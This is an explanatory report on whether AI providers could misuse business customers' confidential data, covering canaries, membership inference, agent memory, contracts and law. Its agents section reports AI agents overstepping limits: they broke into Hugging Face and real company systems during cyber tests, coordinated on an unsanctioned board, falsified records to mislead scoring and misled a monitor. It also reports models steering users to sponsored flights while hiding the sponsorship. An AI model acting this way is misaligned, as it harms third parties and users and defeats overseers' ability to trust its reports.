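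The coincidence is weaker evidence of copying than it may appear, because a pattern of DNA exists in nature and anyone who searches the right database can find it. Matching proofs of a theorem would be stronger evidence, since two mathematicians could prove it in very different ways. Mestre's explanation also doesn't require customer data. A biologist who knows the field could point the agents towards a promising group of viruses without having seen anybody's chats. That would make the discovery less independent than Anthropic implied, but the complaint would then be about credit and publicity, not confidentiality.

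Neither dispute shows that a lab misused anyone's data. The researchers knew what they had typed but couldn't inspect the training data or the records of who had opened their conversations. The labs could inspect both, but they had a reason to give a reassuring answer.

### Why influence is hard to trace

The pair's drafts influenced OpenAI's proof if the proof would have been less likely without them. In principle, OpenAI could test this by training a second model on the same data except the drafts and giving it the same problem. But agents that start from the same prompt can take different paths, so a fair test would need many attempts with each model. At an illustrative $3 million per attempt, 20 attempts with each model would cost $120 million, plus the cost of training the second model.

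De-identification protects customers' privacy, but it can make it harder to trace how their data was used. Once a provider has removed names and account numbers, it may no longer know which passages came from which customer. This may be why OpenAI said it couldn't rule out a contribution from the pair's data. The lab could still search the training data for sentences from the drafts, if the researchers agreed to supply them, but it would probably miss an idea that someone had reworded.

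Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia, suggested in *A Modest Proposal* that mathematicians demand documentation of exactly how OpenAI got its result, including the agents, the training data, the prompts and their dates. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts. These could show whether OpenAI staff had given the agents a hint, but not what the model had learned in training, which Buckmaster had asked about twice.

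### Canaries

A customer can plan ahead by planting a "canary", a random string that appears nowhere else, in the material it sends to the provider. It can later check whether a new model shows signs of having been trained on that string.

Suppose Halden Pumps, the imaginary manufacturer, invents a code for a prototype by picking four characters at random from a set of 32, which allows 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible codes. Halden includes the same sentence about the prototype, containing the chosen code, K7QM, in several documents. When the provider releases its next model, Halden puts each possible code into that sentence, records the probability the model assigns to that code, and ranks the codes from most to least probable.

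Carlini, Liu and colleagues introduced a score for this test, called exposure, in *The Secret Sharer* (2019). If *N* is the number of possible codes and *r* is the rank of the planted one, then

exposure = log₂ *N* − log₂ *r*

If K7QM ranks first, its exposure is 20 − 0, or 20 bits. A model not trained on the code would be equally likely to put it at any rank, so Halden can calculate how often each score would occur by chance.

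| Rank of the planted code | Exposure | Chance of scoring at least this high by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 bits | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | 1 in 1,024 |
| 524,288 | 1 bit | 1 in 2 |
| 1,048,576 | 0 bits | Certain |

A score of 20 bits from a single canary would be very strong evidence that the model had trained on Halden's text. Halden would have to be more careful if it planted many canaries, because with 1,000 of them it should expect about one to reach 10 bits by luck.

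The test works only if the customer can get the model's probabilities for every possible code. Providers of closed models usually return only the answer, or at most probabilities for a few likely next words. Halden could instead ask the model to complete the sentence and see whether K7QM appeared. But if training had raised the chance of that answer to one in 100,000, Halden would need about 100,000 attempts, on average, to see it once. Buckmaster couldn't have queried the model at all in September, because OpenAI had not released the one that found the proof.

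A negative result is also hard to interpret. A random code looks like an identifier, so a program that de-identifies text may delete it and keep the rest of the document. The blanking program in Mehta's test of chat summaries removed planted strings this way.

Paraphrased ideas are even harder to trace, because nobody can list a million equally likely alternatives to a mathematical argument and rank the real one among them. A model might also favour the argument because it follows from published work. A mathematician could instead plant a distinctive mistake, as mapmakers have planted false streets to catch people copying their maps. But Lean rejects invalid steps, so the mistake couldn't survive in a proof checked in Lean.

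### Membership inference and provenance

Most customers have planted nothing in their data and begin to worry only after a lab announces a result that resembles their own work. To check whether their text was used in training, they would need a membership inference attack, which is an attempt to infer from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. These attacks usually rely on models' tendency to predict text they were trained on slightly better than other text.

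Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested how well an attacker can tell whether a text was in a model's training data in *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025). They gave the attacker an advantage that no customer has by training many comparison models, some with a given text and some without it. The models had up to a billion parameters. The researchers measured how often the attack gave a text from the training data a higher score than a text from outside it. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect attack 1, and in realistic conditions the attacks stayed below 0.7. A customer with one important document needs a reliable verdict on that document, but for many individual texts the verdict depended so much on the randomness of training that it was no better than a coin flip.

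Even a high score can mislead. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2025), Zhang, Das and colleagues point out that convincing evidence needs a known rate of false alarms. Measuring that rate would require a version of the same model that had never trained on the text, and no such version exists. For example, Buckmaster's drafts might score high because OpenAI's model had trained on them, or because it had trained on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. A randomly chosen canary avoids this problem, since the customer knows how a model that had never trained on it would behave.

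Researchers have also looked for canaries that work when an outsider can see only a model's output text. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues found in *The Canary's Echo* (2025) that the strangest canaries, which work best when a tester can see the model's probabilities, leave little trace in the text it generates. Canaries that begin like ordinary text and end strangely did better. The customer would still have had to plant them before the provider trained the model.

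Tracing is much easier when the training data is public. OLMoTrace, a tool the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes an answer from one of the institute's open models and finds matching passages in trillions of words of training text within seconds. A match shows that the passage was in the training data, but not that it caused the answer. OpenAI or Anthropic could run a similar search on its own data for a worried customer. That search would find K7QM, or a sentence copied from one of Buckmaster's drafts, but it would miss the same argument in different notation because it looks for exact matches.

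## AI agents with access to customers' data

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. It can search customers' data much faster than an employee could, and it may open files that nobody told it to open.

Three kinds of agent matter here. Internal agents search the lab's own data stores for its employees. Customer agents work for a customer, with whatever access to code, documents and email the customer grants. Research agents pursue a goal the lab has set, such as proving a theorem, in a workspace the lab controls. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem and those that searched DNA databases for an enzyme were research agents serving the lab's interests.

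### Agents inside the lab

*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a tool that OpenAI built for its own staff. Engineering, sales, finance and research teams use it. More than 3,500 employees use the company's data platform, which holds over 600 petabytes in 70,000 datasets. An employee asks the agent a question in ordinary English, often in the chat program Slack. The agent finds the relevant tables, writes and runs the database queries, and tries again if a result looks wrong. In one example, an employee asked why connector use had dipped in December, and the agent traced the dip to a logging fault.

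The agent has no access rights of its own. It can query only the tables that the employee asking the question is already allowed to see. If the employee lacks permission, the agent reports this or looks for another dataset that the employee is allowed to use. It also links to its query results so that the employee can check them.

Xu and colleagues' examples concern numbers of users and use of features, information that would help a lab choose products. They don't say that the agent reads customers' prompts or files. Without the agent, a product planner who wanted to know which industries had taken up a feature might have had to ask an analyst, who might have asked why. With it, the planner can get an answer in minutes.

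Permission controls don't prevent employees from misusing customers' data, because they check who is asking and not what the answer is for. An employee allowed to see usage by industry to forecast revenue can use the same table to pick a market to enter. But OpenAI's agent may make misuse easier to investigate. It learns from past queries, so OpenAI must keep a record of at least some of them, and an auditor could search that record.

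### Agents working for a customer

An engineer who pastes code into a chat chooses what the provider receives, but an agent asked to fix a bug decides which files to open, and the provider's model processes whatever the agent reads. Dinneen and Vagle warn that labs are embedding their products deep in the operations of their most valuable customers.

Agents can come across sensitive files by accident. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) tests for this by planting private facts in agents' workspaces, in files with neutral names, such as a half-finished loan application called "form". The test measures how often an agent opens such a file during ordinary work, and whether the contents then reach its memory or another user's.

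An AI agent with access to a customer's data should serve the customer, but the lab trained the model, may have written some of its standing instructions, and may monitor the agent. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists "autonomous misbehavior" among the dangers of its most capable models, and Anthropic monitors those models across many sessions. A customer that gives an agent broad access therefore has reason to care whose interests the agent serves, because of both what it does with the data and how much of the data passes through the lab's systems.

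### Whether models favour the company

An experiment on advertising gives some evidence of what models do when a company's interests conflict with a user's. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) identified seven situations in which a chatbot could help a company at a user's expense, such as by hiding a sponsored product's flaw or recommending a harmful service. They tested 23 models from seven families and ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of user.

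Most of the tests involved booking a flight. The model's instructions encouraged but did not require it to favour airlines that paid the booking company a commission. When a user asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

In a second test, the user asked to book a particular flight that wasn't sponsored. Many models brought up a sponsored alternative anyway, often without disclosing the sponsorship.

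| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship when bringing up a sponsored flight |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

Claude 4.5 Opus favoured the company least in the first test but almost never disclosed the sponsorship in the second. A low score on one kind of disloyalty therefore doesn't reliably predict a low score on another. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight's price, length or stops, so the models misled users mainly by leaving out information.

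The researchers also tested whether models respond to how much the company stands to gain. They varied the user's wealth, *w*, from $400 to $200,000 and the commission rate, *r*, from 1% to 20%. If the cheap flight costs *c*ₙ and the sponsored one *c*ₛ, they modelled the chance of a sponsored recommendation as

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β(*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + γ*rc*ₛ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The number α measures a model's baseline tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, β how much the cost to the user affects its recommendation, and γ how much the commission does. Most models responded to the cost to the user, but their response to the commission was less consistent, possibly because some models chose the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly make a difference.

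This suggests the models were mostly following a hint in their instructions rather than optimising for the company's profit. Clearer instructions didn't always help. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to act only in the customer's interest, they often still recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

The study is only indirect evidence about confidential data. The company in the experiment was a booking service that had deployed a model, so it was in the position of a lab's customer rather than a lab. It openly instructed the model to show favouritism, and there is no public evidence that a lab has instructed an agent to use customers' secrets for the lab's benefit. A model needs no special access to recommend an expensive flight, but to exploit a trade secret, an agent would have to recognise its value and then either pass it to the lab or use it in later work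 for someone else. Newer models have also replaced the ones in the study.

In a more direct test, researchers would give an agent one customer's confidential files, then assign it a task for the lab that the files would make easier. They could vary whether the instructions mentioned confidentiality and count how often the agent used the files.

### The July 2026 incidents

Two labs disclosed in July 2026 that agents had broken into other organisations' computers. In both cases the agents were taking cybersecurity tests that required them to break into practice systems and retrieve a hidden piece of data.

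OpenAI had intended its agents to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Many of the agents on the message board had been stuck on tasks that were accidentally impossible. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, more than stealing the answers. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

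OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as dangerous ones "that no human directed". The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. Many agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check how they had found it.

The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face. They later gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers, but OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data. METR didn't examine the intrusion into OpenAI's systems, so OpenAI's claim is based on the company's own investigation. Outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped check that investigation.

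METR's evidence about the Hugging Face attack is much better. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. This was too much for people to read, so the team relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says that, except where noted, the report lost nothing important to its conclusions.

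Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI's disclosure, the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude attacked that company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data.

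At first Anthropic thought these cases were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, since Claude had been told that everything was a simulation. It later found a fourth case and, in a fuller assessment, concluded instead that the models had been reckless and had shown "biased reasoning", interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on. The most worrying model, Claude Mythos 5, kept attacking when experiments made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of its case, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

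These incidents are strong evidence that agents can exceed their authority without anyone telling them to, but they aren't evidence that a lab used customers' trade secrets. The agents were trying to pass tests, and Anthropic found no sign that Claude had goals beyond its assigned task. Anthropic also says the computers it used for the tests had no access to customer data.

The incidents still matter to customers because many promises about confidential data limit who may read it and for what purpose. A lab might ask research agents to find a promising drug without mentioning customers' files. If the agents had access to those files, they might use them because they were useful. This could break a contract without any manager having decided to do so. A lab investigating a complaint would therefore need to check what both its employees and its agents had read. OpenAI's first statement about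 Navier–Stokes covered both.

Checking what an agent has done requires reliable records. METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated, to mislead the scoring system. Anthropic says Claude never tried to hide what it had done. But when the company tested one of its monitoring systems on the case, Mythos 5's written reasoning misled the system, which accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. Records that agents can't alter, kept outside the systems they work in, would be better evidence than the agents' own explanations.

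### Learning across customers

An agent could also carry one customer's know-how to another while working as designed. Many agents keep a memory, a store of notes from earlier tasks that they can search to save time on similar ones. In one example from Xu and colleagues, OpenAI's data agent spent over 22 minutes on a question without memory and 1 minute 22 seconds with it. The agent can save a note for one employee or for the whole company, and it asks before saving.

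Sharing agents' notes within a company is usually sensible, but sharing them between companies could reveal trade secrets. Suppose a battery maker's agent spends a week working out how to stop a coating from cracking, then saves a note: "If this type of coating cracks, slow the first stage of drying." The note names no person, company or product, so a filter for private information lets it through. A month later, a rival's agent meets the same fault, searches the shared memory and suggests the solution. The rival has gained the result of a week's research, although nobody at the provider chose to share it and neither customer knows it happened.

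*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives a similar example from science. An agent learns one researcher's preferred methods for crystallography and writes them into a "playbook" that the whole group shares. When a colleague asks what the group is doing, the agent's summary reveals the first researcher's unpublished work. The agent saves whatever improves its performance and cannot tell which information is safe to share.

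Some researchers are deliberately building shared memory. ShareMem, the system in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), separates reusable experience from each user's preferences. This makes sense for consumers, whose preferences may be private, but a business's reusable experience may be its most valuable secret, as it was for the battery maker. The paper's ethics statement calls for consent and safeguards against unintended sharing.

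Information can leak between users even when a system's designers meant to keep their data separate. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a bug in a memory system that extracted facts from users' notes. If a user wrote that she was meeting someone at 3pm, the system saved that fact without recording her as its owner. It treated facts without an owner as belonging to the whole system, so other users could have received them. The developers found the bug before any outside user was exposed and fixed it with one line of code.

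Separate memory for each customer would prevent most of these leaks. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with invented users in which a search of a shared memory returned one user's entries to another. Developers could block the leak by splitting the store, filtering the search by owner, or checking who owns the results before the agent uses them. Separate stores for each company are probably the safest, because a missing owner label would then expose a note only to other users at the same company.

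Leaks between AI agents in the same customer's account could be a serious problem for a law firm or bank, which must keep its own clients' affairs apart. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a test of a memory service in which an agent could read notes belonging to another group of agents in the same account, despite rules meant to prevent this. After a repair in May 2026, all 36 further attempts to read such notes failed. A law firm whose agents work for both a buyer and a rival bidder would need permissions for each client as well as a separate store for the firm.

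Keeping each customer's agent memory separate doesn't stop a lab's employees from adding one customer's solution to every agent's instructions, or a model from learning it in training, including through continual learning. Anthropic promises not to train on business customers' data without permission, but an agent can pass on a saved note without any training. A customer would also need to ask where its agents' notes are stored and which other agents can search them.

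## What contracts and the law protect

A customer whose provider used its know-how to help another customer would look first to its contract. Both labs' business terms give fairly good protection to the text a customer sends, but much less to what the provider infers from it. A customer that proved a breach might recover no more than a year's fees. Trade-secret and competition law help in only some of the remaining cases.

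### The two contracts

According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic's commercial terms took effect on June 17, 2025. OpenAI's current services agreement is dated January 1, 2026, and the clauses ConductAtlas quotes from it, including the exclusion of lost profits, match the May 2025 version.

| | OpenAI (May 2025 version) | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed uses of customer content | Providing the service, obeying the law, enforcing policies, preventing abuse | Exercising its rights and performing its obligations |
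| Specific ban | Using content "to develop or improve the Services" without explicit agreement | Using content to "train models" |
| Changes to the terms | On notice, with 30 days' warning if OpenAI judges the change material | 30 days after posting |
| Confidentiality after the contract ends | Not on the list of clauses that survive | Continues |
| Lost profits | Recoverable for a breach of confidentiality, gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Not recoverable |
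| Limit on damages | 12 months' payments, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | 12 months' fees |
| Disputes | Private arbitration | Private arbitration |

The omission in the fourth row may be an oversight. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an earlier contract, expressly kept confidentiality obligations in force after termination. The later agreement requires OpenAI to delete customer content within 30 days of termination, with some exceptions, but deletion doesn't affect what employees remember. A departing customer should ask for a term that extends confidentiality past termination.

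### What the training bans cover

Suppose a shipping broker called Calder Freight uses an AI model to plan routes. The model's estimates of port delays are often wrong, and Calder's staff correct them from long experience. The model's provider is considering selling its own logistics tool.

| What the provider might do | OpenAI's "develop or improve" | Anthropic's "train models" |
|---|---|---|
| Train its next model on the corrections | Barred | Barred |
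| Train a classifier to recognise freight questions | Probably barred, unless it detects abuse | Barred, since a classifier is a model |
| Turn 300 corrections into a test set | Barred if the test helps improve a business product | Not covered |
| Use the corrections to rewrite its tool's standing instructions | Probably barred | Not covered |
| Give its planners a summary of Calder's requests | Unclear | Not covered |
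| Count freight questions across all customers | Unclear | Not covered |
| Record how much Calder uses and spends | Not covered | Not covered |

These readings follow the plain meaning of the words, and an arbitrator might disagree. Dinneen and Vagle are less sure about several rows, because neither contract defines "train" or "improve" and a customer may never see the classifier or test that its content helped build.

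OpenAI's ban on using customer data to improve its "Services" is broader than Anthropic's ban on training, because a company can improve a product without training a model. But OpenAI defines "Services" as its products for businesses and developers, along with related software and tools. Read literally, OpenAI's ban might not cover a consumer chatbot or an internal research model.

Other clauses close much of this gap. OpenAI may use customer content only for the four purposes in the first table, and writing a test set for a logistics tool serves none of them. Anthropic treats the same content as confidential and may use it only to exercise its rights or perform its obligations. Its terms give it no right to build tests from a customer's corrections. Dinneen and Vagle concentrate on the training bans and don't discuss these wider limits, so they make the contracts look weaker than they are.

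The wider limits apply less clearly to what a provider derives from content. A summary that repeated Calder's figures for port delays would still contain Calder's confidential information, whoever wrote it, but a count of freight questions would not. Calder's spending appears in the provider's own billing records, and neither contract stops the provider's planners from consulting them.

The labs also seem to read their terms more loosely than a customer might. OpenAI's study of business use sorted millions of ChatGPT Enterprise messages by type of work, which isn't obviously necessary for any of the four purposes. OpenAI may not regard de-identified messages as customer content, or it may have permission under another document. A customer who read only the services agreement would probably not have expected the study.

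### Listing what a provider may do

Dinneen and Vagle propose extending the contract's definition of customer content to everything a provider infers or compiles from a customer's use, including material the customer never sees. They also propose that the contract list the permitted uses and forbid all others.

Calder's contract could then let the provider use its content, and anything derived from it, only to answer requests, send bills and detect specified kinds of abuse. The provider could still record Calder's spending for billing, but its planners couldn't use those records to assess the freight market. The test set and the summary would both breach the contract. If the provider invented a new way to learn from customers, Calder wouldn't need to show that the method counted as "training", because the provider would have to show that the contract allowed it.

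OpenAI's agreement already has a list of this kind for inputs and outputs, so the wider definition would be the more important fix for its customers.

A contract's list of permitted uses can also be vague or grow. OpenAI's earlier terms allowed three uses of content, and the May 2025 agreement added a fourth, preventing abuse. That purpose is reasonable but could justify reading a great deal of traffic. The same agreement lets a customer consent to other uses, without specifying who can consent on the customer's behalf. OpenAI says API customers can opt in to sharing data by, for example, giving feedback in its Playground, a page for trying out models. A junior developer might do that without knowing that the customer's lawyers had negotiated to prevent it.

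### Stronger terms for the government

OpenAI has accepted stricter wording in its agreement for US government buyers, approved on April 30, 2026. It also promises not to use content "to train any models" or "otherwise for commercial advantage" unless the buyer explicitly agrees. The training ban has an exception for fine-tuning and similar work done solely for the buyer. Confidentiality continues after the contract ends.

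These words would bar every use of Calder's corrections in the example, including for a research model. But the promise applies only to inputs and outputs, so the status of metadata remains unclear.

Most companies have less bargaining power than a government and don't know what terms others have obtained. Dinneen and Vagle note that a lab knows which customers have strong protections, while customers with weak ones don't know what to ask for. Labs have given customers better terms after other customers' terms became known. OpenAI's government terms are public, so a business can ask for the same wording. Putting it in a signed order form would help because the order form overrides OpenAI's standard agreement where the two conflict.

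Buying through another company changes which company owes the customer a duty. When a customer gets Claude through Amazon or Google, Anthropic disclaims responsibility for the cloud company's platform, and the customer must rely on its contract with that company. A business that uses an application built on OpenAI's models has even less to rely on, because OpenAI's agreement gives no rights to anyone outside it. A law firm whose documents reached OpenAI through Harvey, for example, couldn't enforce OpenAI's promise to Harvey.

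### Changes and audits

Anthropic and OpenAI can change their standard terms without a customer's signature. Anthropic's changes take effect 30 days after it posts them on its website and don't apply retroactively. OpenAI decides "in its sole judgment" whether a change is important enough to require 30 days' notice. Its other changes take effect when it posts them, and a customer accepts them by continuing to use the service.

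A signed order form protects an OpenAI customer from most later changes to the terms, but not from new terms for features launched after the customer signed. Customers who only clicked "I agree" must accept changes or leave, and leaving is hard for a company that has built its products on one lab's model.

Audit rights might help a customer find out whether a provider kept its promises, but OpenAI's standard terms offer very limited ones. A customer can request a copy of an outside auditor's report on OpenAI's security once a year. OpenAI's data processing addendum, effective January 1, 2026, also lets a customer inspect how OpenAI handles data, but only when data-protection law requires the inspection, at most once a year, and at the customer's expense (OpenAI, 2025). Where that law permits, OpenAI may offer a summary of its audit reports instead.

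The addendum also covers only personal data. Calder could ask how OpenAI handles the names of Calder's employees, but it would have no right to an inspection to find out who had used its figures for port delays, because those figures aren't about any person. The addendum's rules on de-identified data forbid using such data to infer things about a particular person or household, but they don't mention companies. The results of any inspection are OpenAI's confidential information, which would make it hard for one customer to warn others.

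### What a customer could recover

Suppose Calder pays its provider $400,000 a year, and the provider uses Calder's corrections to launch a rival tool that costs Calder $30 million in profits.

| What Calder can prove | Under OpenAI's terms | Under Anthropic's terms |
|---|---|---|
| A careless breach of confidentiality | Up to $400,000, which can include lost profits | Up to $400,000, with nothing for lost profits |
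| Deliberate misuse | Potentially the full $30 million | Up to $400,000, with nothing for lost profits, unless the law overrides the limit |
| Misuse through a beta feature | Nothing, unless the law overrides the exclusion | Up to $1,000, unless the law overrides the limit |

Since Calder's main loss would be profit, it might recover almost nothing under the contract if Anthropic breached it. The last row could matter because labs often release features as betas. Anthropic's $1,000 limit on liability for beta services is in its service-specific terms, which a customer could easily miss.

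The limits also weaken the deterrent against misuse. If a provider gained $200 million from misuse, as in the earlier example, 500 customers of Calder's size would each have to win the full $400,000 to offset that gain.

California law may override the limits in the worst cases. It governs both labs' contracts except those with customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, which fall under Irish law. The facts of the leading recent case, a dispute over barbecue sauce, are close to what AI customers fear.

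New England Country Foods began selling a sauce to the grocery chain Trader Joe's in 1999 and later hired VanLaw to make it. Their 2015 contract barred VanLaw from reverse-engineering the sauce and excluded damages for lost profits. According to the complaint, VanLaw secretly offered to clone the sauce and sell it directly to Trader Joe's, which then dropped New England as a supplier. VanLaw never managed to copy the recipe. New England found incriminating emails only through a separate lawsuit about sriracha.

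In *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc*, a federal court dismissed the claim because the contract limited damages, and the appeal court asked California's Supreme Court whether such limits were valid. Liu (2025), writing for a unanimous court, held that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury to another's person or property. Otherwise, companies could agree in advance on how much they would owe for deliberately harming each other.

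Under the ruling, a contract can still limit damages for a pure breach of contract, even a deliberate one committed for "nefarious or unethical reasons". To escape the limit, a customer must show that the provider also broke a duty independent of the contract, such as the duty not to interfere with someone else's business relationships. The court assumed, without deciding, that New England had shown this.

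Calder would therefore need to prove more than a broken promise about its content. If it could show that the provider stole a trade secret, it would have a much better argument for full damages. Myers, writing for the law firm Wilson Elser, considers the ruling particularly relevant to claims of stolen intellectual property.

Calder would still have to find out what had happened. Both contracts exclude information that the provider developed independently, so the provider could say its own engineers had worked out the port delays. It would also hold most of the records that might prove otherwise. Arbitration is usually private, so even a customer that won might not alert anyone else. Both contracts also bar class actions, which makes it harder to challenge a provider that takes a little from each of thousands of customers.

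### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law protects information that has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. If a provider takes or misuses a secret, or threatens to, a court can order it to stop or to delete the information.

Giving a secret to an AI provider doesn't necessarily end its legal protection. Dinneen and Vagle warn that it might if the provider has no express duty of confidentiality, but both labs' business terms impose one. An employee who pastes the secret into a personal account puts it at greater risk, because consumer terms may allow training on it. Secrets included in feedback are also at risk, because both labs can use feedback freely. After an OpenAI customer's contract ends, OpenAI might argue that a company serious about secrecy would have insisted on confidentiality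 obligations that outlasted the contract.

The owner must also identify the secret precisely. Calder could claim a table of average delays at 60 ports, compiled from ten years of its own shipments, but not "everything our brokers typed in 2026". Trade-secret law can protect a collection of facts that are each public, but only if the collection is valuable because it is secret.

This requirement fits some kinds of misuse much better than others. A stolen formula or block of source code is easy to identify. But Dinneen and Vagle expect most of the value in customers' AI use to come from ordinary knowledge applied in a particular business and spread across millions of words. A provider that learned how freight brokers think might gain a great deal without taking anything a court would recognise as a secret.

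The remedy depends on where the information went. If the provider kept Calder's table in a file, it could delete it. If a model had learned the figures, removing them would be much harder, but a court could still bar the provider from using them in its logistics tool, or make it pay royalties. Either might satisfy Calder, since its main worry is the competing tool.

### US antitrust law

Dinneen and Vagle explain why US antitrust law probably wouldn't help customers when a powerful supplier uses their information against them, either before or after the supplier enters their market.

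Suppose a provider refused to let Calder use its best model unless Calder let it train on Calder's data. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, punishes companies for shutting out rivals, not for imposing hard terms on customers. Since the provider doesn't yet sell logistics software, Calder isn't its rival. Calder might have a case if the terms also stopped it from using other labs' models, because that could help the provider build or keep a monopoly in AI.

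A year later, the provider launches its logistics tool and becomes Calder's rival. Shippers now have one more supplier to choose from, which courts generally regard as good for competition. Using power in one market to compete in another isn't illegal by itself. Calder would have to show a dangerous probability that the provider would monopolise Calder's market, and it might go out of business long before it could prove that.

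The labs' market shares make an antitrust case even harder. Brookings cites figures that gave Anthropic 40% of the enterprise market at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. The market is concentrated, but no lab has a monopoly. Even a monopolist can sometimes refuse to deal with a competitor, Brookings notes, so Calder might have no claim if the provider cut off its access. Brookings, whose donors include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, concludes that protection would require a new law, which Congress is unlikely to pass soon.

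State law adds little protection. California's Unfair Competition Law can cover conduct that threatens to become an antitrust violation, which might help customers stop a provider from demanding their data. Dinneen and Vagle consider the law's remedies weak, and too late to help a customer whose information the provider already has.

### European law

European competition law is more promising, because a dominant company can break it by exploiting its customers, even without shutting out rivals. The European Commission used this law to get Amazon to promise not to use independent sellers' non-public data for its retail business.

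The Digital Markets Act turned a similar promise into a general rule for the largest online platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. A gatekeeper may not use non-public data from its business users to compete with them. The rule covers data those users supply directly, data the platform infers from their activity, and aggregated data. A rule like this for AI would cover the summary of Calder's requests and the count of freight questions, which the labs' contracts may not cover.

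But the Act covers only listed types of service, and only companies the Commission has designated as gatekeepers for those services. Dinneen and Vagle noted in August 2026 that the Commission had left AI services off the list. Cloud computing is on it, so a designated cloud company would have to obey the ban in its cloud business. That wouldn't necessarily help a customer who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

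Dinneen and Vagle also doubt that European enforcement would work well. Cases can take years, and by then a provider may have taken over the customer's market.

### Proposed duties

A phone company inevitably learns whom its customers call, when and how much. Under US law, it needs a customer's consent to use this information for its own marketing or other lines of business. Dinneen and Vagle suggest a similar duty for AI providers, which would forbid them to exploit information derived from a customer's use of the service without express consent.

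The telephone rule protects facts about how customers use the service, the part of the record that AI contracts cover least. The rule is weaker for aggregate information about groups of customers, which phone companies have more freedom to use. An AI rule with the same exception would let a provider count its customers' questions about freight and use the totals to plan a logistics tool.

Ramzanali and Rajan have drafted a rule for Congress to enact that would forbid a company that offers an AI model from using "nonpublic business information derived from a third-party app" to compete with that app. The words "derived from" could cover summaries and metadata, which would make the rule broader than either lab's contract. The rule would protect Cursor or Harvey, whose products are apps built on the labs' models. But it might not protect a drug company whose scientists type questions into Claude,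 because the company sells medicines and has no app for the lab to compete with.

The draft would also require proof that the provider used the information "for the purpose of competing". A planner who looked at usage data to forecast revenue and thought of a new product a month later might not have broken that clause. A rule limiting who could see the data would be easier to enforce than one based on what people intended to do with it.

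Ramzanali and Rajan leave open who would enforce the law, suggesting the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), another agency, state attorneys general or the injured companies. The FTC could try to write neutrality rules for AI providers under its existing powers, but they expect that to lead to litigation. The FTC can already treat a broken privacy promise as a deceptive practice, though it would first have to learn that the provider had broken the promise.

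Dinneen and Vagle make three other proposals. Congress could let companies share their negotiated data terms without fear of an antitrust case, as it did in 1984 for joint research by US chipmakers. Governments could require labs to disclose more about their training data and submit to outside audits. The EU's AI Act already makes developers of general-purpose models document their training for regulators. Lawmakers could also set fixed damages for each violation, so that a customer with a small or unprovable loss would still have a reason to sue.

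Of these, fixed damages would help most with the limits on liability, and disclosure would help most with detection. If Calder could prove that a provider had used its corrections, but not how much business Calder had lost as a result, the provider would still owe a fixed sum.

The case against acting now is that nobody has shown labs are doing this. Dinneen and Vagle accept that strict rules could hold back useful products, and that customers of the displaced companies might be better off. A narrow duty answers part of this objection, because it would let a lab enter the freight business with its own research and stop it only from using what Calder had told it in confidence.

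## Zero data retention and its exceptions

A contract restricts what a provider may do with a customer's text, but the customer has few ways to check whether the provider complies. Many businesses therefore ask for zero data retention (ZDR), a promise not to store prompts and responses once the provider has processed a request.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both concluded that some serious misuse of their models would go unnoticed unless software could compare many requests over time, which requires someone to store those requests. Anthropic at first stopped offering zero data retention for its strongest models. Both labs have since built systems that can keep the text in the customer's own storage.

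### What ZDR covers

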